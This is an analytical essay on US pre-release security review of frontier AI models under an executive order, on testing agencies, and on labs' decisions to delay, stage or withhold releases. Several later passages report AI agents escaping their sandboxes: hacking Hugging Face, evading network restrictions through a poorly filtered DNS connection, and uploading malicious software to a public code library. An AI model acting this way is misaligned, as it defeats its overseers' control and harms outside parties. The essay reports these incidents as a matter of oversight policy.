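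The draft that companies saw in May would have let them voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies before release. Fortune (2026) reported that agencies would have each model for up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90 days. The difference matters because a maximum would let agencies finish early, while a minimum would require them to hold every participating model for three months.

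On 21 May, hours before the planned signing, President Trump called it off. He said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among those who had objected. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

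Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the order gave Commerce's own AI testing centre no separate role.

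The departments first had to develop a classified process for benchmarking how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This phrase is slightly unclear and could refer to the threshold, the decision about each model, or both.

They then had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer can choose to ask the government whether a model meets the threshold. The order refers to models "under development", so a developer could ask long before launch.

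If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This staged release may come much earlier than public release, though people often describe the review as taking place in the 30 days before public release. For Mythos Preview, the gap between the two releases was about nine weeks, so with a full 30-day government review first, the public would have got a model of that class about three months after the review began.

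The order also requires the framework to protect the lab's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders. The lab and the government would jointly choose the trusted partners, whose early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A test result can make a model a covered model, but the order gives no agency the power to stop the lab from selling it, however alarming the result. The order also does not cover dangers other than hacking, so a model that was only moderately good at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could stay below the threshold.

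### An unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was finished by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish the framework and that the order doesn't require it to.

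Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. The order, by contrast, has a measured threshold and doesn't exclude open models.

Nolan notes that the framework excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Some developers of open models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models.

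During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reports that "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the lab's own staff, in which case the limit would be one of the few rules anywhere that restrict internal use. But the order calls for protection against insider risk, so the limit might apply to government employees instead. Even if Nolan is right, the limit would last at most 30 days, and staff might already have used the model for months.

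The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the public could never examine a model release in time if it was reviewed under secret rules. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that almost everything in them was blacked out, leaving little beyond the names of two officials involved.

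On 30 October the government refused to release anything further from the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index that came with the refusal:

| Records withheld | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | 31 July |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
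| 28 messages telling labs which partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The government argued that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified and that the administration simply didn't want to share it widely. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the document was classified later or the official was speaking imprecisely.

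There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because labs can't train a model on questions they have never seen. That argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework, since knowing how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners wouldn't help a lab raise a model's score. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which may justify withholding the names but not the criteria for choosing them.

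### Whether the government reviewed GPT-6 Astra

It probably did. OpenAI's chief executive was showing Astra to officials in Washington at the end of July, and the company attended the White House briefing on 4 August. Nolan reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, which made it an obvious candidate for a framework about hacking. The messages clearing partners for early access also continued until two weeks after Astra's release, but the index names no models, so those messages may not have concerned Astra.

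The first organisations got Astra on 3 September, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review if it started on 4 August, the day of the briefing. OpenAI may also have shared the model earlier under an informal arrangement. The first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework. At the time of that message, OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

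A government review, if there was one, may not have delayed Astra much. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing of its own, and launched the model 27 days after first finding evidence that it had critical hacking abilities. The government could have tested the model during that time. It is unclear what the government found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

### The agencies doing the tests

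The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the most obvious civilian body for this work, but it has lost two directors since April. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the first lost the job within days of being hired and the second resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

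CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The tokens OpenAI used in its September attempt on the Millennium problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The comparison is a little unfair because a lab can give testers free access, but CAISSI would probably struggle to pay for a realistic test of 10,000 agents working together.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. About three weeks earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

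Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope the move will bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. The danger of interference is greater because CAISI no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't compare them with what the White House announces.

UK AISI has more money, but its access depends on the labs and perhaps on Washington. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. If Britain qualified under the order's terms, its testers could receive a covered model only after American agencies had tested it. If the lab then gave the model to all its partners at once, UK AISI would be testing a model already in use. The two countries would learn more and save up to a month by testing at the same time and comparing results.

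### How much of a model's life a review takes

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A 30-day review is therefore equal to 40% of the time between the two releases (30 ÷ 75 = 0.40). For other review lengths, and for OpenAI's average interval of 57 days, the shares are:

| Length of review | Share of the 75 days | Share of the average interval | Normal gain on Epoch's index in that time |
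|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 30 days | 40% | 53% | 1.2 points |
| 90 days | 120% | 158% | 3.5 points |

The 90-day review in the May draft would have been longer than any interval between the main Anthropic and OpenAI releases from late 2025 to November 2026, so each lab would have been ready to submit its next model before the government finished reviewing the last one.

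If the lab keeps training while the government tests, a 30-day review delays every model by 30 days but doesn't change the interval between releases, so customers don't get 40% fewer new models. They are always a month further behind, which at the normal pace is a gap of about 1.2 points. The gap is smaller if the lab would have spent some of those weeks on its own tests anyway. It is larger if the lab's staff can't use the model during the review, because that could slow work on the next one.

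Government reviewers may find the pace of releases harder to manage than the labs do. If every main model from Anthropic and OpenAI had needed a 30-day review, the government would have had an average of 1.04 models under review at a time (30 ÷ 58 + 30 ÷ 57, using each company's average number of days between releases). Adding Google and Meta would probably require several teams working at once. An agency without enough staff would have to shorten its tests or make labs wait.

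The White House reportedly prefers to review models close to launch, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them. Reviewers could instead do much of the work on earlier checkpoints, then spend a week or so confirming the results on the final version.

### What a result is worth after the model changes

If the government was still testing Astra in the last days before its release, OpenAI was training the stronger Navier–Stokes model before those tests ended.

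Evidence that a model is dangerous usually remains useful after a stronger model is released, but evidence that it is safe goes out of date much faster. If experts show that Astra can break into hardened browsers, it is reasonable to assume that a stronger successor can too. But a model that can't quite carry out an attack may be followed 75 days later by one that can.

Testers can allow for this with safety margins like those the labs use. They need a margin of about two and a half months of progress to cover a successor that arrives on trend after 75 days. But if that successor were as far ahead of trend as Mythos Preview was in hacking, they would need about nine and a half months. A margin that large will cause many false alarms, so testers have to choose between stopping some harmless models and missing some dangerous ones.

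Labs also change models without replacing them. The right response depends on what has changed:

- After further training, testers should repeat the ability tests, because the model may have learned something new.
- New tools or agent software also call for new ability tests, as Astra's puzzle scores show.
- If only the safeguards have changed, earlier tests of the unprotected model still apply, and testers need to repeat only the attempts to get round the safeguards.

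Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a test of what those weights can do without safeguards applies to both. But a successful test of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't show that Mythos 5 is safe to release to the public. Executive Order 14409 contains no rule about updates, so either the framework must specify or the lab must decide when a changed model needs another review.

A model's test results keep some value after better models are released. Fable 5 passes risky requests to Opus 4.8, so tests of the older model remain relevant to what Fable 5's users can do. A government that gives successive models the same secret test can also measure capability jumps without worrying that labs have trained towards it. Even rough results from such tests would be very useful to forecasters if governments published them.

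### Who should do the testing, and with what powers

The administration wants testing to be voluntary and to concentrate on hacking. The order's opening section credits America's lead partly to its refusal to burden companies with regulation. Labs may also share more with an agency that can't ban their product. But a lab that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Hacking is a sensible place to start because the evidence of danger is strong, success is easy to check, and the NSA knows a lot about real attacks.

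In practice, refusing the government may be risky. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, another agency gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic responded by suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, since a company may feel unable to refuse but has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

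Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants testing to be compulsory, with published limits on what the government can do. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. It proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private firms that the government licenses and inspects.

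Amodei had previously favoured transparency laws such as California's SB 53 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a premature law might regulate the wrong things. He decided because of Mythos Preview that this was no longer a good reason to wait. His argument is persuasive for hacking but less so for loss of control, where there is much less agreement about what a good test would look like. A government official with the power to block Mythos 5 would also have faced the same ambiguous evidence about biological and chemical weapons as Anthropic.

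There is also a risk that a government would use this power against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" about two months before the White House began drafting its order. Amodei would confine the power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These would matter a lot, though the essay gives little detail about them. (Anthropic can also afford extensive testing more easily than a small competitor can, so it has a commercial interest in this debate as well as a public one.)

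Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) aims mainly for better evidence. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from the AI labs. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Commerce Department's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

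This is probably the easiest of the proposals to adopt, since it wouldn't require a general licensing system. It wouldn't work on a lab that refuses to take part, and Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take more time and money. A research centre that works regularly for the Pentagon is also not entirely independent of the government, though it is independent of the labs.

Some in Congress want a civilian agency in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that people can see and question a civilian agency's decisions more easily than those of the national security agencies. A civilian agency would probably still need the NSA's help to judge how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are.

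Opponents argue that any review helps rivals and delays defenders. Chinese companies don't have to wait for American agencies. Delaying every American release by a month might reduce the four-month lead over open-weight models, many of them Chinese, to three months. But if the open-weight models are partly distilled from American ones, they would be delayed too.

The concern about defenders is harder to dismiss, because the order puts the government's 30-day review before access for trusted partners, who include the people who need to fix their software. If attackers can download a similar model four months after a lab finishes its own, a full review uses up about a quarter of the time available for repairs. Letting a few defenders use the model during the review would avoid most of this delay, but it would give them a model that nobody outside the lab had finished testing.

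## Deciding when and to whom to release a model

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. In 2026, labs and governments made four kinds of decision, and news reports often called all of them delays or pauses:

| Decision | Example from 2026 | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January | Anthropic | To improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights |
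| Delay internal use | Anthropic limited its staff's use of a frontier model, as it disclosed on 30 November | Anthropic | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
| Stage a release | In late June, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first | The White House asked and OpenAI agreed | Cybersecurity |
| Withhold general release | From April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability |

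Training delays and release delays are easy to confuse. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and, separately, paused the general release of new models until its misuse filters improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model to gain six weeks.

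These decisions affect the release gap differently. If a lab trains its next model later, both its staff and its customers wait longer, so the gap hardly changes. Limiting internal use narrows the gap, because staff lose some of their head start. A staged release maintains the gap for everyone without early access, and withholding general release maintains it for all ordinary customers until the lab sells an equally capable model.

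### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that write or run software other people depend on, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. These organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports a lot of widely used open-source software.

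Choosing big software makers was efficient, because one fix from Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic picked the partners itself, and some, including Amazon and Google, are also its investors. A regional hospital with old, badly maintained systems couldn't use the model to check them, though it probably needed the help more than Apple did.

### The government's list for GPT-5.6

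GPT-5.6 also went to selected customers first, this time at the government's request. On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Trump administration wanted a short list of trusted partners to get the model first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

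OpenAI had good reasons to agree, even though Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed three weeks earlier, makes such arrangements voluntary. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline since 12 June because of a government directive, so OpenAI could see how damaging a dispute with the government might be. Waiting would also hurt OpenAI less than usual while its main rival's best public model was unavailable.

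The preview lasted about two weeks. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 15 days after Altman spoke to staff and eight days after Anthropic restored Fable 5. It is unclear whether officials approved the wider release or stopped vetting customers. The government is withholding messages about early-access partners that begin the day after Altman's announcement, so some of them probably concern GPT-5.6. If so, they contain the best evidence of how officials chose between customers.

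### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI slowed its own work later that summer. It paused some work on 7 August, when it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that Astra might have these abilities.

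OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened and tested its research environments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations.

The pause was also fairly short for at least one important model. OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 28 August, ten days after the statement. This run may have been the large one it had put on hold, or a smaller one that the pause didn't cover.

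The new protections soon failed. On Sunday 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) explains that the agent used a poorly filtered connection to DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was much better than in the Hugging Face case, where agents began coordinating in early May and the break-in came in July.

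OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its newest model and stopped running it with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades made after the first incident were not enough. The company decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment measures, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. ChatGPT and the public API stayed available throughout.

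The effect of these pauses is hard to see in OpenAI's release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with an average interval of 57 days. The pauses may therefore have made customers wait two or three weeks longer, but the previous intervals ranged from 28 to 77 days, so the difference could easily be normal variation.

Anthropic had similar problems. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which a model had escaped a test environment, one of which involved uploading malicious software to a public code library. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

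### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

By September, Dario Amodei had decided that investing more in safety was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). The sequel, published on 30 November, described what Anthropic was doing about it.

The first measure is to delay training. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks because it had decided they needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Johnson adds that the company could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

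The second measure affects customers directly. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. The reason, according to the passage Johnson quotes, was that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause ends when they are, and no date is set. Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, remained on sale.

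The third measure limits internal use. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for other work during that time, such as safety research. Because the wait starts after training, it is unclear whether researchers may use checkpoints before training ends. If so, they could get much of the benefit before the wait begins.

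Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if the most dangerous capabilities were six Claude generations away, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

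### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effects of the six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

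The estimate is so low because it assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their algorithms and data on smaller runs, so the big run will probably start from a better design in January than it would have in November. Freed-up chips can also run more experiments. If Anthropic had stopped all capabilities research for six weeks, the effect would have been much larger.

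A 14-day wait has more effect in the simulation, provided the lab keeps it up for every new model. Better AI normally speeds up the research that produces the next model, and the wait slows this loop each time round. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Together, the two analyses give these delays:

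| Length of wait | Until AI fully automates AI research | Until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns of results come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. Amodei proposed the 60- to 90-day wait as a legal requirement. Both analyses find that it has a modest effect, which Gould and Bostock explain by noting that researchers keep using the best model already in use during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse than the new one. The September essay expressed hope that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

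Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier, so a lab following its wording could probably still use minor upgrades immediately. The figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a theory of how AI speeds up research that nobody has been able to test at such high levels of automation. I wouldn't be surprised if they were off by a factor of two or more.

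Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. If six weeks of security work prevents a theft, the delay will have been worth far more than two or three days. One reply to StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow the company down more than the delay, depending on how many move and for how long.

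### The argument for withholding a model

The argument for withholding a model has four premises: the model could help people do serious harm, its safeguards aren't ready, limiting access reduces exposure, and the lab can use the model more safely than the public could.

There is good evidence that hacking by AI models could do serious harm. Amodei changed his mind about compulsory testing because of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold. The usual objection is that a new model matters only if it adds to what attackers can already do. Small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, so withholding Mythos Preview didn't keep those flaws secret. The objection is weaker for writing working attacks, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. Still, OpenAI released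 Astra with stronger safeguards two days after confirming its rating, so a dangerous ability alone doesn't settle whether to withhold a model.

The state of the safeguards is therefore crucial. A lab that knows its filters miss dangerous requests has an obvious reason to wait, but because it sets the standard and judges its own progress, outsiders can't tell whether a long wait is justified. Critics can also point to Fable 5, which passes risky requests to an older model. This is a good solution when the filters work, but it doesn't help much if they can't detect risky requests, and that seems to be Anthropic's current concern.

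Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but each added partner gives attackers another way in. If each partner had a 1% chance of letting an attacker into its account, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with ten partners and 40% with fifty. Open-weight models also catch up in about four months, so limited access mostly delays wider availability. How useful that delay is depends on how many flaws the partners fix and how quickly everyone else installs the updates.

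The claim that internal use is safer is the weakest of the four. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI, during tests with reduced safeguards. A lab has fewer staff than customers and knows them better, but the staff's agents may have wider permissions and access to the code that trains the next model. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Without strict internal controls, that would protect the public from misuse by customers but leave the risk of a model escaping about the same.

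The argument is therefore most convincing for a short delay with a definite purpose, such as giving software makers time to fix flaws. It is much less convincing as a reason to keep a model inside a lab indefinitely.

### The argument for releasing it promptly

Defenders need good models too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before similar attacking abilities become widespread. Each week that a lab withholds a model leaves defenders less of this time. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells these models, but the reasoning is sound, though incomplete.

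A lab can give defenders access to a model without releasing it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. However, a list of fifty organisations leaves out most of the people who run vulnerable systems. A general release would reach them, but it would reach attackers on the same day. Attackers can often move faster because they need only one working exploit, while a hospital may have to test an update for weeks before installing it. When the risk is hacking, it therefore seems better to expand the list quickly than to release the model to everyone.

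Prompt release also lets society adapt. Teachers, employers and independent researchers learn what a model can do by using it, and find strengths and faults that a lab's own tests miss. If a lab skips several releases and then sells a much better model, everyone has to adjust to the whole change at once. But people can learn through use only about harms they can recover from, and new models already arrive about every eight weeks, which is too fast for most institutions. People can also learn a lot from a slightly weaker model. Helping society adapt is therefore a good reason to avoid long gaps between releases, but a poor reason to release any particular model a month earlier.

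The third argument is that secrecy concentrates power. A lab that keeps its best model has a research tool nobody else can buy, and whoever chooses the early users decides which companies get an advantage. A bank that was left out could reasonably object if its competitor was included. Anthropic had that power over access under Glasswing, and White House officials had it during the GPT-5.6 preview.

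General release fixes only part of this unfairness. The lab still owns the weights, sets the price and can withdraw the model, and only rich customers can afford to run thousands of agents. A lab can also be open about a model without selling it, as Anthropic was when it published test results for Mythos Preview. Publishing the criteria for choosing early users would address much of the unfairness with very little loss of security.

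### What a rival's plans change

Withholding a model prevents less harm once a rival releases one that is just as dangerous. Suppose each week of waiting prevents 3 units of harm and deprives the lab and its customers of 1 unit of benefit. A nine-week wait then has a net benefit of 18 units if no rival releases a comparable model. If a rival releases one after two weeks, the last seven weeks prevent no harm, and the wait has a net loss of 3 units (2 × 3 − 9 × 1 = −3).

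But the lab could wait for those two weeks, release its model when the rival does, and still gain 4 units (2 × 3 − 2 × 1). So a rival's expected release is a good reason to shorten a delay but a much weaker reason to go first. Labs also have a commercial reason to go first, because the first to release may win customers who don't return to its rival. If each lab expects the other to go early, both may release sooner than either thinks wise.

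Anthropic faced a mild version of this in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was weaker at hacking, so restricting Mythos Preview still kept a substantial extra ability from attackers. If GPT-5.5 had been equally good at hacking, continuing the restriction would have had little point.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, which could apply even before a rival had reached a dangerous level of capability. Google's framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole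 industry, because one company's precautions do little if others don't take them.

These clauses are reasonable in principle, since a lab that holds back alone may give up a lot without protecting anyone. But a second dangerous model can still add risk if it is cheaper or easier to misuse. The lab also decides for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, and it does so under commercial pressure.

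Shared limits would avoid the problem, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has called for them. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the September essay, Pachocki promises that OpenAI will unilaterally stop scaling if necessary, but argues that it can't solve the problem alone and that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination. In November he suggested that developers could agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen and colleagues think this would be good but less effective than other proposals. Loss is hard to compare between labs, and a limit on it wouldn't restrain reinforcement learning.

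Many of the labs' employees want something similar. In late July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had over 1,000 signatories, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In the text quoted by Reece (2026), they argue that society "may need the option to buy time".

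Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the United States cannot pause. This only partly addresses the staff's request for the means to slow down together, which a government could develop without deciding to use them. But many people share Bessent's concern about falling behind, including people who want to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

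Amodei hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. New recruits help by telling the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei accepts that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the racing along with the safety practices, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Rivals have adopted some practices, such as staged release, but it is hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic's example or acting because their own models had become dangerous.

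Lifland would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This plan depends on being able to tell fairly quickly whether China is slowing down too, which is one purpose the staff petition's tools would serve.

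The size of the American lead limits how long the country can wait alone. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so losing a full six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size. But if Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the delay also gives up very little of the lead. A delay long enough to make a real difference to safety would give up more, and an agreement with rivals would matter most for a delay of that length.
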